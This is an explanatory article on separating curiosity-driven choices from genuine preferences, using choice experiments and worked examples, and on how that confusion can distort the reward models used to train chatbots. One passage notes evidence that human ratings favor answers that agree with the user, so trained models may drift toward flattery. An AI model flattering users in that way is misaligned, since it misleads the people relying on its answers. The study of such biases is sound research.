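# Distinguishing curiosity from preference in behavioral data used to train AI

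## What is the difference between choosing something and trying it out?

People often choose things because they like them, but they also choose things to find out whether they like them. Recommender systems, and many methods for training AI models such as chatbots, learn from records of human choices and usually treat both kinds of choice as evidence of liking.

In a record of restaurant bookings, a diner who has eaten at the same restaurant for years books a table at a place they have never visited. Perhaps they expect the new place to be better. Or perhaps they expect it to be a little worse but go anyway, because they will be eating out in this town for years and a possible new favorite is worth risking one dull dinner. The booking looks the same in both cases, but the diner's choice on their last night in town would differ. They would still book the new place if they expected a better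 meal there, but would go to the old one if they only wanted to find out what the new place was like.

### Informed preferences and exploratory choices

An *informed preference* is what a person would choose if they already knew what each option was like. The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), defines it slightly more broadly as what a person would prefer if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He contrasts informed preferences with actual preferences, which appear in what people do and say. He treats informed preferences as theoretical constructs. Nobody can observe them directly, so they have to be inferred.

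An *exploratory choice* is one that someone makes wholly or partly to learn about an option. Most real cases are mixed. For example, the diner may be in the mood for Thai food and also wonder what this cook does with it. *Information value* is the expected gain in later choices from what someone learns by trying the option now. The *horizon* is the number of later choices in which they can use what they learn. If the diner leaves town tomorrow, the horizon is zero and so is the information value.

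Some people want information even then. *Intrinsic curiosity* is wanting information for its own sake, when it cannot improve any later choice. Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019), in *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, isolated it with a task in which 257 people would receive the sum of two randomly drawn prizes and could look at only one of the two beforehand. Looking changed nothing about the payment. Even so, all but 14 of the participants followed a consistent pattern in what they chose to look at. Most leaned towards the more uncertain prize, the one with the higher expected value, or both. In a companion task, people gave up points to learn a prize early, though not many points. Harsanyi had already treated curiosity as a desire in its own right, comparable to hunger, that need not serve any further pleasure. (Whether it then counts as a preference that a trained system should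 respect is a further question.)

Exploration is easy to confuse with error, but it doesn't require a false belief. In Harsanyi's example of error, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment, when medicine A would cure him. The diner thinks the new restaurant is probably worse and may well be right, yet it can still make sense to go. Harsanyi's term "mistaken" fits this case badly because he applies it to any actual preference that disagrees with the informed one, which would include a sensible experiment with a disappointing result.

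A taste for variety is different from curiosity. Someone can tire of a favorite dish and order another they know well. In *Is variety the spice of life?*, Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011) found in three experiments that people who consumed without a break preferred a varied sequence to repetition of even a better-liked item. The preference reversed when a slower pace let the satiation wear off. This explanation doesn't involve learning, but in purchase records, switching because of satiation looks the same as switching to learn. *Variety-seeking in product choice behavior*, a thesis on food choice, criticizes many statistical models of buying for only separating repeat purchases from switches, which reveals little about why people switched.

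### How choices become training data

Inferring what people want from what they choose is called *revealed preference*, and economists usually trace it to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. If a shopper could have had either of two things and took one, the economist infers that the shopper preferred it. Economists know that this inference can be wrong. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five circumstances in which people's choices are more likely to differ from their actual interests: passive choice, complexity, marketing by third parties, choices spread over time, and limited personal experience, which is the one that gives people a reason to explore.

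Online services apply revealed preference on a very large scale. They infer what users prefer from the *interaction log*, a record of what users did, such as clicks, purchases, ratings, retries and follow-up messages. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes how recommender systems usually predict clicks, while their designers hope to identify preferences. Its main illustration is an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats, and so fills up with Doritos that the owner would rather not have around. The owner knows what Doritos taste like but lacks the self-control to avoid them. An exploring user's behavior also differs from their preferences, but because they don't yet know what the options are like.

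Developers of chatbots use comparisons as well as logs. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, they train a model towards the kinds of outputs that people preferred in recorded comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one chatbot answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The human judge preferred the second answer. Developers use many such judgments to train a *reward model*, which scores outputs, and then use those scores to train the chatbot.

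The step from judgments to scores needs a formula, and the standard one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It makes the chance of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by 1 has a 73 percent chance. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the data can determine only the differences between scores, not their absolute level.

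In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the assumptions behind RLHF: each person has a preference about the responses, the task captures it, and pooling many people's answers recovers the true signal. They find these assumptions reasonable when judges agree on what they are judging, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. They are mainly concerned about people who answer without having a view or who make one up on the spot. Exploration is a separate problem because it can arise even when these three conditions hold. A user with stable tastes and a clear question may still pick the stranger of two answers to see where it leads.

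### What goes into a choice

A simple way to organize all this is to say that people take the option with the highest apparent value at the time, and that apparent value has three parts:

apparent value = expected enjoyment + information value + noise

Expected enjoyment is how much the person thinks they will like the option, given what they know now. It is not yet an informed preference, because experience can change it. Information value is zero for an option the person already knows completely. Intrinsic curiosity, where it exists, also draws the person to the unfamiliar option, but unlike information value, it does not depend on having later choices in which to use what they learn.

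Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, note that noise is whatever the model fails to explain. They imagine someone who skips their usual restaurant because they have just seen an ex walk in. This choice has a good reason, but a scientist who does not know about the ex will record a random lapse. Noise can also help people explore, since a person whose choices vary more will choose unfamiliar options more often by chance. Psychologists call this *random exploration*, and they call a systematic pull towards less-known options *directed exploration*.

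The usual statistical models of choice leave out the value of trying an option to learn about it. In *Learning Models*, a survey of research on how consumers learn about brands, Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013) observe that, with few exceptions, these models assume buyers know the attributes of every option perfectly. When that is true, buyers have nothing to learn and the omission is harmless. But buyers who are unsure may choose an unfamiliar brand over one with higher expected utility, because of what the survey calls the "gain from trial". The Bradley-Terry model has the same gap. It gives each option a single score, which includes everything that made people choose that option, apart from noise.

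### A worked example

In this example, the diner's usual restaurant has a value of 0, and the new one has a value, Q, that the diner does not know. The diner's belief about Q is a normal distribution with mean −0.3 and standard deviation 1, so they expect the new restaurant to be somewhat worse but are far from sure. One visit reveals Q exactly.

A single visit with no dinners to follow costs 0.3 on average. But at every later dinner the diner, who now knows Q, can go to whichever place is better, and so gets Q or 0, whichever is larger. The average of that is

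E[max(Q, 0)] = 0.3814 − 0.3 × 0.3821 = 0.267

where 0.3814 is the height of the standard normal curve at 0.3 and 0.3821 is the probability that Q is above 0. In plainer terms, there is a 38 percent chance that the new place turns out better than the old one, and when it does, it is better by about 0.70 on average. The rest of the time the diner goes back to the old place and loses nothing further. Without the trial, each later dinner would be worth 0, so the whole 0.267 is gain.

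| Later dinners | Expected enjoyment of the trial | Information value | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.300 | 0 | −0.300 | stay with the old place |
| 1 | −0.300 | 0.267 | −0.033 | stay with the old place |
| 2 | −0.300 | 0.534 | +0.234 | try the new place |
| 3 | −0.300 | 0.800 | +0.500 | try the new place |

The diner declines to try the new restaurant when there is one later dinner but accepts when there are two, even though their tastes and beliefs are the same. Anyone who treated both decisions as evidence of taste would wrongly conclude that the diner had changed their mind about the food. Accepting doesn't show an informed preference either. If a hundred diners in this position each try a different new restaurant, about 62 will have booked one they would have passed over had they known what it was like.

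Whether the trial is worthwhile depends as much on uncertainty as on the number of later dinners. If the standard deviation is cut to 0.5, each later dinner gains only 0.084, so the trial is worthwhile only if four or more dinners follow it.

The physicist Richard Feynman worked out a version of the restaurant problem with many restaurants over lunch in the late 1970s. Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026) deciphered his notes and proved his answer optimal in *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*. Suppose every restaurant's worth lies between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and one visit reveals it. With n nights left, including tonight, the diner should try a new restaurant unless they have already found one worth more than √n / (√n + 1). On the last night that threshold is 0.5. With nine nights left it is 0.75, so the diner should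 try a new restaurant with an expected worth of 0.5 rather than return to one they know is worth 0.7.

The same researchers gave the problem to 2,520 people, who made imaginary visits over 7, 14 or 28 nights. Their thresholds fell roughly in a straight line as the nights ran out, whereas Feynman's solution is a curve. They also explored more in the first few nights than the straight line would predict. Participants saw numbers on a screen rather than eating meals, but their choices still changed with the number of nights left, while the task and the goal stayed the same.

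### What identification means

Suppose an analyst has the bookings of a very large number of diners like the one in the example, all with two later dinners ahead of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that Bradley-Terry noise affects only the decision about the first visit. With a total of +0.234, about 56 percent of the diners will try the new restaurant. A reward model fitted to those bookings will score the new restaurant 0.234 above the old one, although every diner expects to enjoy it less. That score also predicts that 56 percent of the same diners would choose the new restaurant on their last night in town, when the correct figure is 43 percent.

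Whether the analyst could have done better with more bookings is a question about *identification*. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of how econometricians use the word, Lewbel (2018) calls a quantity identified if two things together determine it uniquely: what one could learn from unlimited data of the kind one has, and a model, meaning the assumptions one is willing to make about how the data arose. The question comes before any estimation, because no estimator can reliably recover a quantity that isn't identified.

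The diners' expected enjoyment fails this test. Unlimited bookings would establish the 56 percent exactly, and with it the total of 0.234. But that total could be −0.3 of enjoyment plus 0.534 of information value, 0 plus 0.234, or 0.234 plus 0. Each split predicts the same bookings, so more bookings could not show which is right. Kleinberg and colleagues make the general point with sonar. A submarine commander cannot convert echo times into distances without knowing the speed of sound in water, which has to come from physics. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a related theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann, that observation cannot reveal both a person's preferences and their degree of rationality without normative assumptions.

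Suppose the analyst also has bookings from diners with only one later dinner, and knows which diners are which. About 49 percent of this group try the new place, which puts their total at −0.033. The gap between the groups, 0.267, is the value of one extra dinner's worth of information. Subtracting that value from −0.033 leaves −0.3, the expected enjoyment. This works only if the two groups have the same tastes, the same uncertainty about the new place and the same amount of noise, and if each later dinner adds the same information value. The analyst cannot be sure of any of this from bookings alone. If people who stay longer in a town also like its food more, the analyst will mistake part of their liking for curiosity.

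## How can experiments measure exploration in human choices?

The analyst with the restaurant bookings had to assume that diners with one later dinner and diners with two had the same tastes. An experimenter can avoid that assumption by giving the same person both kinds of decision, in an order unrelated to the person's tastes. They can also control what the person knows about each option before choosing.

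### The Horizon Task

Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the Horizon Task in 2014, and psychologists have used it often since. In the version that Wang and Wilson ran, participants play a long series of games. Each game has two slot machines, and each play of a machine pays between 1 and 100 points. Payouts vary around the machine's average with a standard deviation of 8 points, so a single play gives only a rough estimate of that average. One machine's average is always higher, by 4, 8, 12 or 20 points. Participants know that one machine is better but not which one, and the averages change with every new game.

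A game goes like this:

1. A row of empty boxes shows how many plays the game will have, either five or ten.
2. For the first four plays, the participant must play whichever machine the computer highlights, and sees what it pays. In some games these forced plays go once to one machine and three times to the other, which psychologists write as [1 3]. In the rest, each machine gets two plays, written [2 2].
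3. The participant then chooses freely. A five-play game has one free choice and a ten-play game has six.

The analysis focuses on the first free choice because, at that point, short and long games differ only in how many choices are still to come. In both, the participant wants points and has seen four payouts. Psychologists call the two conditions "horizon 1" and "horizon 6", counting the current choice. If we count only later choices, as in the restaurant example, the horizons are zero and five. What the participant learns from the first free choice is therefore useless in a short game, but they can use it five times in a long one.

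The forced plays solve a problem that affects almost any record of free choices. People keep returning to the options that pay well, so they end up knowing most about the options they like best. The unfamiliar option then usually looks worse too, and someone who chooses it could be seeking information or just making a mistake. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random*, found almost no correlation just after the forced plays between which machine was better and which one the participant had played more. A strong correlation appeared as soon as participants began choosing for themselves, which is why most analyses set aside the later choices in long games.

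In [1 3] games, a second payout from the less familiar machine tells the participant more than a fourth payout from the other. If people choose the less familiar machine more often in long games than in short ones, they show directed exploration. In [2 2] games, neither machine offers more information, so the best choice is the one that has paid more so far. People sometimes choose the other machine anyway, and psychologists count any increase in these choices from short games to long ones as random exploration.

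Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, gave the task to 82 students. The students chose the less familiar machine 51.5 percent of the time in short games and 54.9 percent in long ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Their choice of the lower-paying machine rose clearly, from 28.8 percent in short games to 35.5 percent in long ones. Wang and Wilson's participants showed clear increases on both measures. A longer horizon therefore does increase directed exploration on average, but the increase can be small, at least among students playing for points.

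Experiments need short games as a baseline because some people favor uncertain options even when they have no use for the information. In Sadeghiyeh and colleagues' short games, individual participants chose the less familiar machine from 19 to 84 percent of the time. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* notes that taking the short games into account controls for these differences in attitudes toward ambiguity.

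Subtracting a baseline can mislead, however. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues found a correlation of −0.30 between impatience about money and directed exploration, which fits the theory that people who care less about future rewards should explore less. But in long games, where theory predicts the effect, impatience was unrelated to choosing the less familiar machine. The correlation came from short games, in which impatient people chose that machine *more* often, and the subtracted score alone doesn't show this. The researchers suspect that impatient people also like risk.

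### Separating the information bonus from noise

Counting choices is a crude method because it ignores how much better one machine looked than the other. The usual model includes this:

difference in value = reward difference + information bonus × information difference + side bias + noise

The participant chooses the right-hand machine when the total is above zero, and the left-hand one otherwise. The reward difference is the average payout seen on the right minus the average on the left. In a [1 3] game, the information difference is +1 if the right-hand machine is less familiar and −1 if the left-hand machine is. In a [2 2] game, it is 0. Side bias accounts for people who tend to favor one key.

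The *information bonus* is the number of points that directed exploration adds to an option's apparent value. A person with a bonus of 6 treats the less familiar machine as if it had paid 6 points more than it did. Analysts estimate the bonus and the amount of noise separately for short and long games. The increase in the bonus from short to long games measures directed exploration, and the increase in noise measures random exploration.

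If the noise has the usual logistic shape, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra terms. The chance of choosing the less familiar machine, ignoring side bias, is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(D + A) / s))

where D is how many more points that machine has paid on average, A is the information bonus, and s sets the amount of noise. The table shows how often three imaginary people would choose the less familiar machine.

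| Average payout of the less familiar machine | No bonus, s = 5 | Bonus of 6, s = 5 | No bonus, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points lower | 31% | 60% | 40% |
| The same | 50% | 77% | 50% |
| 4 points higher | 69% | 88% | 60% |

The bottom row distinguishes the bonus from the extra noise, whereas in the top row both seem to make people more adventurous. When the less familiar machine is already ahead, a bonus makes people choose it more often, but noise makes them choose it less often, because noise moves the probability of every choice towards 50 percent. To see this difference, the experimenter has to vary the payouts and know what they were. Someone fitting a reward model doesn't know how much better one chatbot answer is than another, which is what they are trying to estimate.

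Zajkowski and colleagues found evidence that the two kinds of exploration also depend on partly different brain processes. They used magnetic pulses to inhibit the right frontopolar cortex, an area at the front of the brain, in 25 people. In long games, this lowered the information bonus by about 4.8 points compared with stimulation of a control site but didn't detectably change the noise.

They also describe how optimism can look like an information bonus. Suppose someone expects slot machines to pay 60 and gives that expectation as much weight as one observed payout. The person has seen one machine pay out once and another three times, and both have paid 50 on average. The person's estimate is (60 + 50) / 2 = 55 for the first machine and (60 + 150) / 4 = 52.5 for the second. The person will therefore lean towards the less familiar machine by 2.5 points, even without any wish to learn about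 it. Comparing short and long games helps separate optimism from an information bonus, provided the optimism is the same in both.

Estimates for individuals are much less dependable than averages for groups. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, tested 175 people twice, six weeks apart, on the Horizon Task and two similar games. Their reliability score is 1 if people keep exactly the same positions relative to one another and close to 0 if their positions in the first test don't predict those in the second. In the Horizon Task, directed exploration scored 0.30, and the other measure, how much less people follow expected payouts when the horizon is long, scored 0.105. One likely reason for these low scores is that subtracting one noisy estimate from another leaves an even noisier one.

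People who explored a lot in one game did not reliably do so in another. Directed exploration in the Horizon Task correlated only weakly with directed exploration in the other two games (0.12 and 0.17). Simplifying the models improved agreement between games, but the resulting measures were strongly related to working memory. It is therefore unrealistic to expect to measure a user's curiosity once in a laboratory and then subtract it from everything the user clicks on.

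### How random is random exploration?

A participant can have good reasons for a choice that the model treats as noise, and some of those reasons might come from information on the screen. For example, the model uses only the average payout, but a participant might be swayed by a high payout on the last forced play.

Wang and Wilson tested for this by showing people the same game twice, several minutes apart so that they wouldn't notice. Both versions had the same forced plays and payouts. They recruited 80 students and analyzed the 65 who clearly learned which machine was better. Including the other 15 did not change the main results. The students played an average of about 154 games each, which gave about 65 repeated pairs per person.

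If people's choices depended entirely on what was on the screen, they would choose the same machine both times. If the noise were instead drawn afresh each time, some pairs would disagree, and the expected number is easy to work out. Let p be the probability of choosing the machine with the lower average. The person makes that choice twice with probability p², and chooses the better machine twice with probability (1 − p)². The rest of the time the two choices differ:

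P(inconsistent) = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

Someone who picks the lower-paying machine 30 percent of the time should therefore be inconsistent in 42 percent of pairs.

Analysts have to do the calculation separately for easy and hard games. Suppose p is 0.1 in half of the games and 0.5 in the other half. The overall average is still 0.3, but the expected inconsistency is 34 percent, the average of 18 and 50 percent. An analyst who used the overall 0.3 would expect 42 percent and would wrongly attribute the difference to hidden reasons. Wang and Wilson avoided this by calculating the expected figure for each reward difference and information condition before combining them.

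Participants were less consistent than they would have been if what was on the screen fully determined their choices, but more consistent than if the noise in their choices had been entirely new each time. This was true for [1 3] and [2 2] games and for both horizons. Participants were also less consistent in long games than in short ones, so at least some of what psychologists call random exploration is not a fixed response to what is on the screen.

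Wang and Wilson estimated the proportions by splitting the noise term into a part that stays the same when a game repeats and a part that changes. They attribute about 14 percent of the variability to the first part, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 29 percent. They treat this as a minimum, partly because their method tended to underestimate this kind of noise in simulated data. Up to 86 percent could be truly random, but that figure also includes the effects of anything that differed between the two occasions, such as where the participant was looking or what they remembered from the previous game.

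Repeating a question shows whether someone's reason for choosing is stable, but not whether that reason is liking or curiosity. The information bonus is the same both times, so a person who always picks the unfamiliar option to learn about it will choose consistently.

"Noise" may also be the wrong word for what grows in long games. In a [2 2] game, someone with no side bias who gives points half their usual weight will make the same choices as someone with twice the noise, so choices alone can't distinguish them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, therefore looked at how long people took to choose. They assumed that people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. Choices could then become more variable because people settle for less evidence or because the evidence is poorer. Response times pointed mainly to poorer evidence, meaning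 a weaker signal about reward relative to the noise.

Response times could not show whether the signal had shrunk or the noise had grown. Wang and Wilson's results suggest a smaller signal, because the repeatable and unrepeatable parts of the noise grew by about the same proportion in long games, as would happen if people were simply giving less attention to the points. If so, random exploration involves a temporary loss of interest in the points rather than an extra source of randomness. Confirming this would require measuring brain activity directly.

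### When people avoid what they know least about

So far, directed exploration has meant being drawn to unfamiliar options. In the Horizon Task, this competes with the wish to earn points. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy, 2026) introduces a task without that competition, in which people explored purely to learn.

Participants explored four tables, each with two decks of cards in two colors, such as orange and blue. Their goal was to learn which deck on each table had more orange cards. On each turn, the computer offered two of the tables, and the participant picked one and turned over a card from one of its decks, which earned nothing. A test began at an unpredictable point after at least ten turns. The computer named one of the colors, and the participant earned 25 cents for each table where they correctly picked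 the deck with more of that color. The final sample had 194 people, who played up to 22 rounds over four sessions. The researchers set the sample size in advance, after developing their analysis on an earlier group of 62.

For every turn, the researchers calculated how uncertain an ideal reasoner would be about each table after seeing the same cards. They then compared whether people's choices were better explained by picking the table where the next card would teach them most, the table they were most uncertain about, or the table where they had seen the fewest cards. Uncertainty predicted the choices best.

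People tended to choose the table where they had already seen more cards. Some tables were hard to learn because their two decks had nearly the same color mix, so people kept going back to them and stayed uncertain. An analyst who measured unfamiliarity by counting past encounters, as would be natural with a log, would have wrongly concluded that these people avoided the unfamiliar.

When people were very uncertain about both tables on offer, they tended to choose the one they knew more about. The researchers measured uncertainty in nats. A table scores 0 if the person is sure of the answer and 0.69 if they have no idea, so the two tables together can score at most about 1.39. People switched to the table they knew better when the total passed 1.28, roughly the total for someone who is 66 percent sure of the answer for each table. About 22 percent of turns were above this threshold.

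Abir and colleagues think people do this to save mental effort. Choosing well between two barely understood options is hard, and sticking with the better-known one may be easier. The evidence for this is indirect. People who explored well took longer to choose. Repeating the last choice was quicker, and people who tended to do that also tended to avoid uncertainty more when there was a lot of it. But the researchers could not directly test whether avoiding uncertainty saved time, because the turns on which people avoided it were also the hardest. High uncertainty was also more common early in a round. The pattern remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but no experiment has yet varied uncertainty separately from how far into the round people were.

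The people who avoided uncertainty the most also tended to be those who sought it the most at other times, and they did slightly better on the tests. But among people who sought uncertainty equally, those who avoided it more did worse.

These results are a serious problem for the simplest way of correcting choice data, which is to assume that people always give unfamiliar options the same positive bonus and subtract it. Suppose a person would like two options equally but, feeling lost, leans away from the less familiar one by 0.2. Their choices make that option look 0.2 worse than it is. Subtracting a standard bonus of 0.3 then makes it look 0.5 worse, more than doubling the error. Such mistakes would be most likely when all the options are new to the person, which is when an analyst would probably expect the most exploration.

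One of Witte and colleagues' games had four options whose payouts drifted over 200 choices. In both sessions, people on average avoided the options they were less certain about. The information bonus therefore depends on the task and on how much the person already knows, and it can be negative.

### Curiosity about information with no use

The Horizon Task is designed to measure the exploration people do because they have later choices to make, not intrinsic curiosity. Someone who simply enjoys finding things out will enjoy it in both short and long games, so comparing the two cancels out that enjoyment. Intrinsic curiosity stays in the baseline, mixed with optimism and a taste for risk.

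The two-prize experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues isolates it better, because participants received both prizes whichever one they looked at. The prizes differed in their average size and in how widely they could vary. Someone who only wanted to know their total as accurately as possible should always have looked at the prize with the wider range, whatever its average.

Of the 257 participants, 43 behaved roughly like that, favoring the wider range and ignoring the average. About half (127) favored both the wider range and the higher average, and 45 responded only to the average. The researchers' explanation is that people like to savor good news, and can savor a prize more once they are certain of it. In another version, with losses instead of gains, 140 people tended to look at the smaller loss, which fits the same explanation.

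In the companion task, where learning a prize early cost points, the median participant was willing to give up only about 27 points, worth about 5 cents, to satisfy this curiosity. People may well look at things out of curiosity when looking is free, as it usually is online, and stop when they have to give something up.

Many people want to look at options they expect to be good, as well as ones they are unsure of. This pull towards higher averages makes it harder to separate curiosity from liking, because an analyst can't look for curiosity only among the unfamiliar options. In this experiment, looking at a prize and receiving it were separate events, so looking was not a way to get more money. A click on a film's page is harder to interpret, because it might mean that someone wants to watch the film or only that they enjoy reading about it.

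### What the laboratory controls

All of these experiments depend on information that an ordinary log leaves out. The experimenter sets the horizon and tells participants what it is, but a log doesn't usually show whether a customer expects to buy a kind of product once or every week for years. The experimenter also decides what people see before they choose, so how much they know about an option doesn't depend on how much they like it. A log may begin long after the user formed their opinions, and it leaves out whatever they learned from friends or advertisements.

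The main advantage of these experiments is that the experimenter already knows what people want. Participants are paid for points or correct answers, and the experimenter knows what each option has paid, so they can tell that someone gave up 6 points to learn something. Nobody has a similar scale for how much a particular user enjoys a song or a chatbot's answer. The experiments are good evidence that people explore, and that how much they explore depends on the horizon and on what they know. But none of them has tested whether an analyst can recover unknown tastes from exploratory choices, because the researchers chose the goal in each case.

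Researchers can use some of these controls in other settings. Those who study food orders and online shopping can follow the same customers as they gain experience, although they usually can't assign the horizon. A team that pays people to compare chatbot answers could assign it by telling a random subset of them that they will keep using the chatbot they choose.

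## How do exploratory choices distort the comparisons used to train language models?

Chatbot developers fit reward models to the choices of annotators, the people who compare answers, as if annotators chose answers only because they liked them. Simple arithmetic shows what happens when they choose for other reasons, such as curiosity.

### What a reward model recovers

Suppose many annotators compare an unusual answer, A, with a conventional one, B. If they knew both kinds of answer well, they would like A less, by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale. But they also want to see where A leads, which adds an information bonus to its apparent value. The chance that an annotator chooses A then has the same form as it did for the less familiar slot machine:

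P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b) / s))

where d is the preference difference (−0.5), b is the bonus, and s is the amount of noise. The Bradley-Terry model has no b and fixes s at 1.

Without a bonus, 37.8 percent of annotators choose A. A bonus of 0.8 raises d + b to 0.3, and 57.4 percent choose it. For a single pair, the best-fitting scores make the predicted share match the observed share:

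fitted difference = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

For 57.4 percent, the log-odds are 0.3, the sum of −0.5 and 0.8. The reward model therefore scores A higher than B, although informed annotators would prefer B.

Noise has a milder effect. If there is no bonus but s doubles to 2, 43.8 percent choose A and the fitted difference is −0.25, half its original size but still in B's favor.

Collecting more comparisons fixes the noise problem but not the bonus problem. With n comparisons, the standard error of the fitted difference is about 1 / √(n × share × (1 − share)). In the noisy case, developers might be unsure which answer is preferred after 100 comparisons, but 10,000 would be enough to identify it correctly. In the case with the bonus, the 95 percent interval is about −0.1 to 0.7 after 100 comparisons and 0.26 to 0.34 after 10,000. Developers become more certain that the difference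 is 0.3, but the actual preference is −0.5. As with the restaurant bookings, even with unlimited data they could learn only the sum of the preference and the bonus, not the size of each.

Training can then magnify the error. Developers usually train a chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behavior. Liu and colleagues write this as maximizing the expected score minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. With only two answers, A and B, maximizing this multiplies the original odds of A by exp(score difference / τ). The last column of the table assumes that the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often and that τ is 0.25.

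| Why annotators choose | Share choosing A | Fitted difference | How often the trained chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 37.8% | −0.50 | 12% |
| Preference plus a bonus of 0.8 | 57.4% | +0.30 | 77% |
| Preference with twice the noise | 43.8% | −0.25 | 27% |

Halving every score has the same effect as doubling τ, so developers can make up for uniform noise by lowering τ. But if the scores rank the worse answer higher, lowering τ makes the chatbot give that answer more often.

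A bonus can do less harm than this. If both answers are equally unfamiliar, their bonuses cancel, because only the difference between scores matters. If A is the unfamiliar answer for half of the annotators and B for the other half, about 39 percent choose A overall, and the fitted difference is −0.43, close to the true value. If only some annotators explore, at least 62 percent of all annotators must have the bonus of 0.8 before A moves ahead. The bonus is a serious problem when the same kind of answer is unfamiliar to most annotators and they only slightly prefer the alternative.

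### How novelty can earn a reward

A reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it relies on features that answers share. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of features, and the weights come from a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Suppose annotators have no lasting preference for an unusual format but add 0.8 to their valuation of any answer that uses it, because they want to see more of it. The regression will give that format a weight of 0.8. The reward model will then add 0.8 to the score of every answer in that format, including answers to questions where nobody has anything to learn.

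The bonus depends on the annotator's situation as well as the text. It should fade as annotators get used to the format, but the reward model's weight stays the same until developers retrain it. Training could therefore make a format common because annotators favored it when it was rare.

Reward models pick up features that nobody asked annotators to judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews evidence that ratings favor longer answers and answers that agree with the user, and that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. Those findings don't cover novelty, but reward models could learn to favor it in the same way. Some people may also still like unusual formats once they know them well, and a weight of 0.8 on those formats would look the same whether it came from curiosity or from this lasting preference.

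The usual tests of a reward model would miss the problem. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022) checked whether differences in a reward model's scores predicted how often annotators chose each answer. The predictions were very accurate for reward models trained only on helpfulness data. But a reward model that had learned a curiosity bonus would also pass this test, because the same bonus would affect the choices used in the test.

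### When choosing an answer teaches the annotator something

In the Horizon Task, participants see what a machine pays only if they play it. Annotators who compare two finished answers can read both before choosing, so they usually learn nothing more from the choice. Even annotators with strong intrinsic curiosity can satisfy it by reading.

Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, have little reason to explore because the conversation doesn't continue after they choose. Three to five of them independently judge only the last answer in a conversation and explain their choice in a sentence or two. The dataset includes only the three judgments that agree most. This would remove the choice of a single annotator who was exploring, but not the extra value that most annotators gave an answer out of curiosity.

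Annotators may be uncertain about an answer even after reading it in full. Bai and colleagues found that their annotators often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. An annotator who chooses such an answer has misjudged it rather than explored, because choosing it doesn't test the address.

People can learn more from choosing an answer when the conversation continues from it. Lambert (2025), in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that developers normally collect a preference only on the final turn, but when they collect one on every turn, the conversation traditionally continues with the chosen answer. Two well-known datasets work this way.

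In Anthropic's data collection, annotators held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn they saw two answers and chose the one "with which to proceed". The helpfulness data contain about 118,000 comparisons, with about four in a typical conversation, so an annotator making the first comparison could expect around three more. If one answer offered to write a sonnet, an annotator who wondered whether the model could do it could choose that answer and find out.

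Several features of the project might have encouraged this. Early on, about 20 people produced 80 percent of the data, and Anthropic decided whom to keep working with mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. It also discouraged repetition, and Bai and colleagues suspect that experienced annotators drifted towards "more esoteric interactions". People who talk to the same models for weeks have a long horizon, since what they learn in one conversation can help them in the next. However, Anthropic selected people for variety in what they asked, not for curiosity in what they chose.

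Other features worked against exploration. Anthropic instructed annotators to choose the more helpful and honest answer. Most of the data came from people who earned a fixed amount per task, which encouraged them to finish quickly. Annotators also rated the strength of each preference, and Anthropic dropped comparisons with the weakest rating. That probably removed some choices where curiosity decided between nearly equal answers, but it would have kept any that a curious annotator rated as strong.

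The instructions did ask annotators to think ahead in one respect, by letting them reward an answer that drew out information to help the AI "later on in this conversation". A clarifying question, for example, might deserve to win although it gives the user nothing yet. In that case the model learns about the user, whereas an annotator who explores is learning about the model. Either motive can lead someone to choose an answer that is less useful right now, and the dataset records both in the same way.

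Bai and colleagues found that their reward models predicted annotators' choices somewhat more accurately on the first turn of a conversation than on later turns, across which accuracy was roughly constant. This is weak evidence against a large amount of random exploration at the start of conversations, because if annotators chose more variably when they had more turns ahead, their first choices should be the hardest to predict. But first turns may be easier to predict for other reasons, such as having less context, and a systematic pull towards unusual answers would not necessarily lower accuracy.

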